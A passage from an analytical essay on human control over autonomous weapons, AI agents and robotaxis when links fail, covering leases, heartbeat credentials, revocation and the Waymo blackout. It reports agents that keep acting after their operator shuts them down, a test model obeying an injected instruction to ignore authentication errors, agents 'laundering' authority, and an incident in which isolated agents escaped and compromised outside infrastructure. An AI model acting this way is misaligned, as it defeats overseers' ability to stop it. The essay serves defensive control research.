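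The clearest claim of full autonomy concerns Russia's V2U, a drone that can circle while it looks for a target and then crash into it. Russia deployed it in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. This account comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and even if it is right about what the V2U can do, it does not show how often the drone has chosen its own target in combat.

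A similar question remains open from the civil war in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this. A drone's wreckage can show which sensors and software it carried, but not necessarily which setting its operators used. The setting matters for the American Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. If operators follow that procedure, an Altius that loses its link before the decision cannot attack.

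Both sides in Ukraine also counter jamming without adding autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Radio jamming has no effect on the cable, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Public evidence from Ukraine indicates that drones now in use can complete an attack without a link once a person has chosen the target. Some drones probably also choose targets themselves, but how much either side relies on them is unknown.

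### Whether approval before launch is enough

The dispute about human control is largely about when a person has to exercise judgement. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. Suppose jamming also cuts the swarm's link on the way.

People who accept approval before launch can argue that a commander planning a strike may judge better than an operator with a few seconds and a blurred picture. The commander can study intelligence, consult a lawyer, choose an area without civilians and set a time limit. Armies have also long used weapons that nobody can call back, such as artillery shells. Another argument, described in Small Wars Journal (2026), is that designers can build the necessary checks into the weapon. If every attack needs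 a working link, an opponent can prevent attacks by jamming it.

The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks, because a shell soon lands near where the gunner aimed it, while the swarm chooses its target later, from vehicles the commander may never have seen. A tank moving at 30 km/h can travel 2.5 kilometres in 5 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it could be 10 kilometres away, and the area is about 314 square kilometres. Quadrupling the delay makes the area 16 times as large, and the commander knows correspondingly less about who else is in it.

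Prior approval to attack stays valid longer when the target is a warship on the open sea or a fixed radar station. A radar also broadcasts a signal unlike those of most civilian objects. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radar on its own since the early 1990s.

In the example, the approval covered one formation, which no longer exists. The swarm may not attack every tank of the same model, since the directive excludes types of target. Just Security considers it uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks that belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike would be responsible if the swarm did so and broke the laws of war. A commander who wants to remain responsible for the result would have the swarm break off.

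The opposing case is that such a decision should not depend on the commander's caution. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. The paper accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail, but says that current AI models are most dangerously fragile in those same conditions, where "a human fail-safe is structurally absent". The evidence on generalisation supports this concern, because a battlefield under jamming is likely to contain decoys, smoke and other things absent from the model's training data.

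If the minimum is a person's approval for each attack, the jammed swarm has to break off its attack, whatever it finds. If the tanks have scattered, a cautious commander would have ordered this anyway. But if the formation is still together and easy to recognise, the rule forbids a strike that prior approval would have permitted. The tanks then survive because somebody switched on a jammer, and they may go on to kill people whom the strike would have saved. Supporters of a minimum have to accept this risk or pay for links that are harder to jam. They could also allow exceptions for targets such as ships and radar stations, where a mistake is less likely. Even with a working link, an operator may judge badly, because one person may face more decisions than anyone could consider properly.

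*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". It compares the orders for an autonomous weapon to advance care directives, in which patients decide on their medical treatment in case they later cannot speak. A commander would draw up an "advance control directive" before deployment, when there is time to deliberate. For the swarm, the directive could permit an attack only if at least eight of the ten tanks are within one kilometre of each other and no more than 25 minutes have passed since the sighting. Otherwise, the drones would return or crash in an empty field.

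In the example, these conditions clearly require the swarm to break off. They also give an investigator a document to compare with what happened, which a general approval to attack does not. But like any mandate, the document may not cover every situation. Suppose the tanks are still together, but their crews have climbed out and are trying to surrender. If no condition covers this, the outcome depends on how the swarm's software handles it. A commander could also write conditions so broad that they exclude almost nothing, in which case "meaningful" would need a definition as much as "appropriate" does.

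The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from July 2026, takes a similar approach by requiring "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". Responsibility determines who is accountable after a strike. It protects people from a mistaken strike only to the extent that it makes commanders more careful.

Approving an attack before launch seems defensible when the weapon is very unlikely to mistake its target, few civilians are nearby and the attack follows soon after launch. A swarm searching a town for scattered vehicles meets none of these conditions. Requiring a person to decide at the time of the attack would then prevent mistakes that no plausible set of advance orders could rule out.

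American military planners expect autonomy to increase. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing the change. In them, the Pentagon envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and accepts that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Monitoring and approval both need a communications link, but a monitored weapon that loses its link continues unless its orders require it to stop.

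### The revision of the directive and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review of it every year. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest that outsiders can read. Congress may know more, because the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and notify them in writing within 30 days of waiving it, as Basumallik and colleagues explain.

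The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable" and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition will be hard to apply when communications are lost, because nobody can monitor or correct a weapon whose link is jammed. The memorandum leaves open whether the new directive will treat limits set before launch as a form of control or require weapons to stop when monitoring becomes impossible.

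Congress is meanwhile considering its own rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) summarises the version that the Senate's armed services committee completed on 10 June. Weapons would have to let people supervise them and intervene in or end an attack. They would also need fail-safes for manual control, monitoring data for their controllers, and records of how they selected targets. The text largely follows a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026), which sorts weapons into two levels by how much danger a malfunction would pose to people.

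The committee also adopted parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which addresses jamming. It calls for fail-safes that enable manual control when a weapon is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". If jamming has cut the only link, manual control is impossible unless the weapon has a second link or somebody is standing next to it. On its own, the clause would therefore rule out many long-range drones. The bill avoids this by adding "when appropriate given system design" and by requiring compliance only as far as practicable. A manufacturer could argue that manual control is not appropriate for a drone designed to work without a link.

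Other parts of Kelly's bill may achieve more. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that selects targets without human supervision, independent testers would have to attack it under realistic conditions, including jamming and disrupted communications. Operators would have to train with degraded links. These requirements do not depend on manual control being possible, and they would produce evidence about how a weapon behaves when it is cut off from its operators.

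According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the Senate text would also in effect ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would turn the directive's central phrase into law. Even if the text passes, the dispute over approval before launch would continue unless Congress or the Pentagon defines the phrase more precisely.

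The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, which would have to update the directive itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this version would also extend the rules to AI that helps plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks. This matters because the argument for judgement before launch assumes that a person does the judging. If an AI proposes the targets and the plan, and a commander approves them after a brief look, there may have been little human judgement at any stage.

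Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had to agree on a common text in mid-November. The bill was still before Congress in early December. A new law would also need people to carry it out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials in charge of ten military AI projects about the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines. The guidelines encourage real-time monitoring, but three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample was small, out of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, some project leaders evidently had no settled plan for supervising their systems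 even with a working link.

### Article 14 and civil systems

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. For civil systems, Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". That wording makes it hard to argue that approval at the start is enough. A repair fleet could come under the article if its AI serves as a safety component in a water or electricity network. The requirement was postponed and will first apply in December 2027.

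The article does not explicitly require a permanent link. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer can build some oversight measures into the system before sale, and these could include a mandate's time limits and stopping conditions. But the people in charge must also, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

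A supervisor at the centre cannot use a stop button on machines in a region that is out of contact. The fleet's operator could station someone in each region with authority to use one. It would be cheaper to have the machines halt after a set period without contact and to argue that this is a "similar procedure". That argument is uncertain, because the article describes something a person does, and a timer runs out whether or not anyone has decided to stop the machines.

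## Withdrawing authority from a system that cannot be reached

Supervisors sometimes need to end a mandate early, for instance when a regional controller starts sending machines to the wrong streets. They can send a stop order while the link works, but no order can arrive during a partition. They also cannot tell whether an earlier order got through, because they hear nothing whether the order or its acknowledgement was lost. If the process requires confirmation, a single offline agent can hang all of it, as Parakhin (2026) notes in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*.

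Supervisors can withdraw a lease without a link to the machine. Unlike an open-ended permission, which lasts until the machine receives an order to stop, a lease allows it to work only until a set time. Each renewal moves that time forward, so supervisors end the machine's authority by no longer renewing the lease. They can tell from their own clock when the lease has run out, but this does not prove that the machine has stopped.

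Leases also work when someone wants to keep a system running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building rules into AI hardware, calls an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because the hardware's owner could block any stop signal. The owner could also block a renewal, but the hardware would then stop when its current licence expired.

A lease needs a rule for handling work that is unfinished when the lease ends. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), an AI agent's lease ends when the task is complete, time runs out, a heartbeat is missed, the budget is overspent or a halt order arrives. A preset rule determines whether the agent finishes or cancels its current action. A repair machine would need such a rule for each type of job, since stopping halfway can do harm.

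### How heartbeat credentials work

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding assistant that launches 50 sub-agents. Each has a token, a digital pass that lets it change a company's software for one hour. The assistant starts producing faulty code and its operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep making changes until their tokens expire. Deochake calls them zombie agents and prevents the problem by making each sub-agent's authority depend on regular signals, called heartbeats, from the agent that launched it.

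The method uses digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check who signed a message and whether anyone has altered it.

1. The parent has one pair of keys for its identity and another for signing heartbeats. It also has a secret from which it derives a private key for each child. The child receives that key and a credential containing a digital fingerprint of the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's own name. It never holds the parent's private keys.
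2. At regular intervals, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current interval. At time t, with heartbeats every Δ seconds, this number is t/Δ rounded down.
3. When the child wants to use a tool, a checker in front of the tool sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with a recent heartbeat. Nobody can record the result and use it again, because the next random number will be different.
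4. The checker confirms that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the credential links this child to this parent, and that the child signed the random number. If any test fails, it refuses.

The checker needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can do all this during a partition. Once the parent stops sending heartbeats, the child's latest one soon becomes too old. The longest the child can keep its access is

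freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds. With a freshness window of 30 seconds and accurate clocks, a child can keep its access for at most 40 seconds after the operator shuts down its parent. The interval adds to the window because a heartbeat carries its interval number, not the exact time. Suppose the parent signs heartbeat 0 at second 0 and the operator shuts the parent down a moment later. The checker accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old, so it accepts this one until interval 4 begins at second 40. If the operator had acted just before second 10, the child would have kept its access for only about 30 seconds.

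In Deochake's system, the parent is an AI agent. In the repair fleet, the centre should sign the heartbeats and the regional controllers should only pass them on. If a regional controller could sign valid heartbeats by itself, its machines would keep their authority however long the region was cut off.

### Tests with AI agents

The longest delay Deochake measured with the recommended settings was 39.2 seconds, just under the 40-second limit. In a smaller test with three levels of agents and an 8-second limit, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts this 0.16-second overrun as a pass, but a deployed system should allow a margin.

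Other tests used agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with settings that gave a limit of 20 seconds.

| Test | Without heartbeats | With heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Five workers after the operator stops their orchestrator | 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, using one-hour tokens | 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds, then none |
| A worker that receives a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors | 20 more calls, with only software guardrails in place | No successful calls, 10 refusals |
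| 49 agents on four levels after the operator stops the top one | Not tested | All 48 others lose access within 16 seconds |

The model followed the malicious instruction and kept trying to use its tools, but the checker blocked every attempt. The protection therefore does not depend on the model's cooperation. A more capable model could not forge the signatures either, though it might be better at finding a tool without a checker.

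Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over a token that lasts one hour (3,600 seconds, compared with a worst case of 40). Against a five-minute certificate, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. Most of the gain comes from choosing a shorter time limit, and a token that lasted 40 seconds would do about as well. Heartbeats make such a short limit practical because one message of about 168 bytes renews every child at once, and no server has to issue a new token to each agent. The heartbeats need about 17 bytes a second, which even a poor link can carry. In the tests, the checks added 0.71% to the time the agents took to finish their tasks.

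The limit starts only when somebody stops the heartbeats. If supervisors take 10 minutes to notice a fault, the machines can do damage for 10 minutes and 40 seconds. The supervisors may also fail to act at all. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A program that sends heartbeats automatically has the same weakness, because it keeps renewing the machines' authority while nobody is watching. The centre could require a person to confirm every hour that the heartbeats should continue, but this would take some of the supervisors' attention.

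### Clocks, keys and the checker

Heartbeat credentials depend on clocks instead of the network. If a checker's clock is 30 seconds slow, old heartbeats look newer than they are, and the worst-case delay in ending authority grows from 40 to 70 seconds. A fast clock ends authority early. Deochake gives the drift of an ordinary quartz clock as 1.7 seconds a day, so such a clock would take more than two weeks offline to fall 30 seconds behind. Deliberate tampering is a bigger danger, because anyone who can keep setting the clock back can keep an expired lease alive. The AI model should therefore have no way to change the checker's clock.

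A thief who copies the parent's private heartbeat key can sign valid heartbeats indefinitely, and the owner can stop this only by telling every checker to reject the key, which requires a link. Deochake assumes the key is stored in secure hardware that attackers cannot read. Each checker must also have stored the public key before the outage, or it will refuse everyone.

The checker has to sit between an agent and whatever the agent acts on. This is fairly easy to arrange for a coding agent, which can change the company's software only through a service that can require proof of authority. But if a repair machine's AI model runs on board and sends commands straight to the motors, nothing checks its credential, and the machine can keep working after the credential expires. The machine therefore needs its own checker, on a separate onboard controller that the model cannot reprogram. When the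 lease expires, this controller should run a safe stopping routine rather than cut the power, which might make the machine drop a pipe.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into the AI chip, each of which would block essential functions unless it had recently received authorisation. To renew it, a circuit generates a random number and the authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so an old licence is useless. Each circuit's allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on, so restarting doesn't restore it. Renewal needs a two-way link because the random number has to reach the authority, whereas a heartbeat needs only a one-way link.

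People often lack the means to stop an AI system. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical capacity, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked legal or institutional authority. The models may have misjudged some incidents, but the pattern fits the robot arm example, where legal authority to stop the machine is useless without a working mechanism.

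### How long a lease should last

A lease that lets a region work offline for an hour also lets it work for up to an hour after its supervisors have decided to stop it. The table compares three leases for a region of 200 machines during a 55-minute outage, assuming that each machine takes one step per second and that each lease was renewed just before the link failed.

| Lease | Machines work for | Machines are idle for | Steps nobody could stop | Steps lost |
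|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 54 min 20 s | 8,000 | 652,000 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 45 minutes | 120,000 | 540,000 |
| 1 hour | 55 minutes | 0 | 660,000 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 660,000 in every row, because every step a longer lease saves is also a step the centre could not have prevented. The 10-minute lease produces the same 45-minute refusal as the CAL theorem, since it limits staleness to 10 minutes. With the one-hour lease, the link returns just before the authority expires. In a longer outage, the machines would take up to 720,000 steps before they had to stop.

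The 40-second limit works well when faults are brief. In Deochake's simulation of a link that dropped 10% of heartbeats at random, checkers wrongly refused only 0.15% of attempts. But after 40 seconds without any heartbeats, every agent freezes, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly warns that short-lived credentials are poorly suited to long-running agents.

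Deochake suggests sending heartbeats over two separate links, which makes an outage less likely without lengthening the lease. Another suggestion is for the parent to sign heartbeats for future intervals and hand them over in advance. An hour's supply would be 360 heartbeats, or about 60 kilobytes, and would amount to a one-hour lease. The parent could cancel them by changing its key, but the change would not reach a checker that is cut off. Deochake also suggests a grace period, which lengthens the lease too.

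Supervisors can get more offline work from a lease of a given length by renewing it often. If they renew a one-hour lease once an hour, the link may fail when only five minutes are left. If they renew it every minute, at least 59 minutes are left whenever the link fails. In both cases, the system keeps its authority for at most an hour after the link fails.

Supervisors can also set different leases for different actions, as the earlier mandate did by allowing far less time for cutting cables than for adjusting valves. The trade-off remains, but people can later undo most of the work they are unable to stop. Before a planned outage, supervisors could extend the lease for reversible work and let the lease for cutting expire.

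### Limiting the number of actions

A fast AI agent can do far more in a minute than a person can. Parakhin multiplies an agent's speed by the length of its lease to calculate how many actions it can take after its authority has been withdrawn.

| Speed | Calls during a 60-second lease |
|---|---|
| 1 call per second, typical of a person | 60 |
| 100 calls per second | 6,000 |
| 10,000 calls per second | 600,000 |

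Even with Deochake's 40-second limit, the fastest agent in the table could make 400,000 calls. Parakhin's alternative is to permit a fixed number of calls, n, after which the agent must request a new permission. If the supervisors withdraw its authority partway through, the agent can make at most n more calls, no matter how fast it works or how long the partition lasts.

Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation. The agent lost its authority at the start and made 100 calls per "tick", the simulation's unit of time.

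| Method | Calls after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Lease of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The agent checks its authority every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| A stop message that takes 5 ticks to arrive | 500 |
| Permission for 50 calls | 50 |

This scenario had no randomness, so the results only reproduce the formulas and provide little evidence about real agents. In a second scenario, with slower agents at a bank, a limit of 60 calls allowed an average of 32 unauthorised actions, compared with 30 for a lease and 15 for stop messages. Counting actions is therefore mainly useful for fast agents, and a stop message can work better when it reaches the agent.

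Limiting the number of actions involves a similar trade-off. An agent that makes 100 calls a second uses up a permission for 50 actions in half a second, and in an outage it then has to stop. A higher limit would let it do more work offline, but also more that nobody could prevent. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so 200 machines with 50 actions each could take 10,000. The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm, because a single call can delete a database. As Parakhin points out, a hostile agent could choose the 50 most damaging actions available.

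A permission with no time limit can also last too long. A machine with three cuts left could make them a month later, when the cables carry different loads. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines a lease by the number of protected actions an agent may take, but lets designers add a time limit. The repair fleet's mandate already combines a daily cap on irreversible repairs with a time limit for each type of job.

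### Authority that agents have passed on

Agents often give part of their authority to other agents, which may pass it on again. When one of them withdraws a permission, the system has to work out who else is affected. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, assume that an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of permissions connects it to a trusted starting point, such as the centre. If G is the whole network of permissions and e is the one withdrawn, the agents that should lose their authority are

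reach(G) minus reach(G without e)

where "reach" means every agent that a chain connects to the centre.

A system can revoke too much. Suppose the centre authorises a water planner and a power planner, both planners authorise the same surveying agent, and that agent authorises a drone:

- centre → water planner → surveyor → drone
- centre → power planner → surveyor → drone

The water planner now withdraws its permission from the surveyor. The second chain is intact, so the same agents are still connected to the centre and none should lose authority. A system that cancels the surveyor and everything below it would wrongly stop the surveyor and the drone in the middle of their work for the power planner.

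A system can also revoke too little. Suppose there is only one chain, and the drone belongs to an outside contractor:

- centre → water planner → surveyor → contractor's drone

If the water planner withdraws its permission, the surveyor and the drone should both lose their authority. A system that searches only the company's own records will find the surveyor but miss the drone, so the drone will keep flying.

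A system should examine simultaneous withdrawals together. If both planners in the first example withdraw their permissions, the surveyor and the drone have no chain left. But a system that examines each withdrawal separately will find an intact chain each time and revoke nothing. In about 21% of cases in randomly generated networks, this mistake left at least one agent with authority it should have lost.

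Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a popular framework for building AI agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had authority from more than one source. They then replayed 320 withdrawals in which an agent still had another source of authority. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn permission wrongly cut that agent off every time. In 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost its authority, searching one organisation's records always missed at least one agent. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these figures do not measure how often the mistakes occur in practice.

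VERA identifies who should lose authority but relies on other systems to send the revocation notices. The contractor's drone would not receive one during a partition. Leases can fill this gap if the drone's checker requires a fresh heartbeat from every level of the chain. The drone then loses its authority soon after the water planner stops renewing the surveyor's lease, even if the company does not know that the drone exists.

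Leases can add up along a chain if every agent may grant a new one-hour lease while its own is valid. Suppose the centre renews the water planner's lease for the last time at 12:00. The planner renews the surveyor's at 12:59, and the surveyor renews the drone's at 13:58. The drone can then fly until 14:58, almost three hours after the centre's last renewal. To prevent this, no lease should outlast the one it derives from.

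Because the surveyor has authority from two planners, it might use the power planner's authority to continue the water job after the water planner has withdrawn its own. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call this laundering authority. Their design requires the system to link each continuing task explicitly to a permission that is still valid and sufficient for it.

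Work can also outlast the agent that requested it. Suppose an agent books a valve to open at 15:00, but its lease expires at 14:00. Cancelling the agent's task or shutting the agent down may not remove the booking from the scheduling system. In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action scheduled in advance still took effect after the system had cancelled the task, and retiring the original authority at its source did not prevent it either. The action was blocked only when the service responsible for carrying it out made its own check at the time of execution. The valve's controller should therefore check the lease again at 15:00.

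Even a perfect check cannot undo what has already happened. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed, and that information already delivered to a recipient cannot be recalled.

### Whether resilience to outages is resilience to shutdown

Designing AI systems to work offline may seem to make them harder to shut down. The argument runs as follows:

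1. A system that is resilient to outages keeps working when it loses contact with its supervisors.
2. The system cannot tell whether the link has failed or its supervisors have deliberately gone silent.
3. It therefore keeps working when its supervisors try to shut it down by going silent.
4. The more resilient AI systems are to outages, the harder they are to shut down.

The second premise is correct, as Deochake accepts, but the first leaves out how long the system keeps working. If it works indefinitely, its supervisors can never stop it by going silent. If it has a one-hour lease, the argument holds only for that hour, because the system then stops whether the link is broken or the supervisors have gone silent. A fleet can be built to survive the loss of any machine, cable or data centre and still need a fresh signature to continue, so resilience to equipment failures need not bring resilience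 to shutdown. The drawback is that a long enough outage will stop a fleet that its supervisors wanted to keep running.

The fourth step could also refer to redundancy, since resilient systems have spare parts and extra copies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that redundancy can keep essential services running during a shutdown, but that extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to interrupt. They do not consider distributed systems inherently uncontrollable. Leases make extra machines less of a problem, because machines that depend on the same heartbeats all stop when those heartbeats stop.

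If only one office can sign heartbeats, a fire there will stop the whole fleet. The owners could instead give keys to three offices and decide how many signatures each heartbeat needs.

| Signatures needed | Offices the fleet can lose and keep working | Offices that must refuse in order to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 |

If a heartbeat needs k of n signatures, the fleet can lose n − k offices and keep running, and n − k + 1 offices must refuse to sign to stop it. Each additional office the fleet can lose is therefore another that must agree to a shutdown. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* raises the same choice between countries when it suggests that licences for AI hardware could require signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments. Requiring all of them would let any one government stop the hardware by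 refusing to sign.

Requiring renewal also fails if an AI can act without passing a checker. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. According to Perez, 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could have used heartbeats to control the agents' access to its computers and tools, but Hugging Face's computers would not have required a heartbeat. An agent that copied itself to a computer without a checker could also keep running after its lease expired.

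Finally, supervisors may be able to let a lease expire but unwilling to. If a hospital depends on the repair fleet for its water, they may keep renewing the fleet's authority despite serious doubts about it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can have the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system but lack a workable alternative to it. Resilience that comes from a human repair crew, or from a second fleet with different software, would make the first fleet easier to stop, contrary to the argument's conclusion.

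## When human supervisors are reachable but overloaded

Central oversight can fail even when every communication link works, because each supervisor can handle only one request at a time. A centre normally needs far fewer supervisors than machines, since the machines need help at different times. But when a single event, such as a power cut, causes the same problem in hundreds of machines, their requests are correlated and arrive together, and there are too few supervisors to handle them.

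### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis did not lose their communications link, unlike the Navy's boats in the Starlink outage. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its taxis spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits for the answer. The assistant advises the car but does not drive it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as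 a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet.

The timeline below draws on Waymo's filing and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
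| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stationary Waymo blocks its way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo blocking a fire engine's route to another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | City staff call again about the ambulance, and Waymo suspends its service |
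| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. City staff called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The hotline had also failed one afternoon in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

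Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled vehicles, which is impossible with 829 cars. Some cars stopped more than once, and some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. Those 63 include cars parked out of the way of traffic, so neither figure shows how many cars blocked a road or for how long.

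Car retrieval was also backed up. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, citing Washington Post reporting, describes a flurry of requests to the city's towing companies. Waymo does not give them a car's exact location, and one operator said finding the car could take 10 minutes to an hour.

The blackout also brought the fire department 58% more calls than on an average day, and the 911 centre about 40% more. A company that counts on firefighters to move its cars is relying on people who will be busy with the same emergency.

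### A fallback that did not start

Waymo explains in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with their assistants. But in the blackout, a car with a working link could wait at an intersection for a slow reply. Heartbeats would not have revealed the problem, because they show only that the centre is still sending, not that anyone there is free to answer. A machine therefore also needs a time limit on each request and somewhere safe to go when the limit passes.

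In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considers this a test of how autonomous a car is. On the industry's scale, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without human help. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

### What Waymo changed and what it withheld

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company said it had also improved training for hotline staff and begun ranking problems by priority.

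It was less open about its capacity. In January, it told the state regulator that even the number of stops was confidential, then disclosed the number three weeks later. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars there were per remote assistant, or when the company would have more capacity. They also gave no figure for the extra staff hired to handle surges.

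Waymo's letter to Markey gives a rough ratio of cars to assistants. In February 2026, the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide and more than 3,000 cars, or at least 43 cars per assistant, though not all the cars are on the road at once. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, but distance probably didn't cause the long stops during the blackout. A message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an overseas assistant, compared with 150 for one in the United States, and the cars stood still for minutes.

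Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", in which the company could not help so many cars at once, and thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Waymo said it delayed the suspension because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo and the city also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo said it noticed no significant problems before about 5 p.m., but the head of the city's emergency department said they started almost immediately. The city's records partly support her account, because they show that its staff began calling the hotline at around 3 p.m.

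Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman call for extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Koopman would also make companies prove they can handle an earthquake. The case for linking the rules to fleet size is strong, because ten stalled cars in a city are a nuisance but a thousand can close an evacuation route.

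### Later incidents and rules

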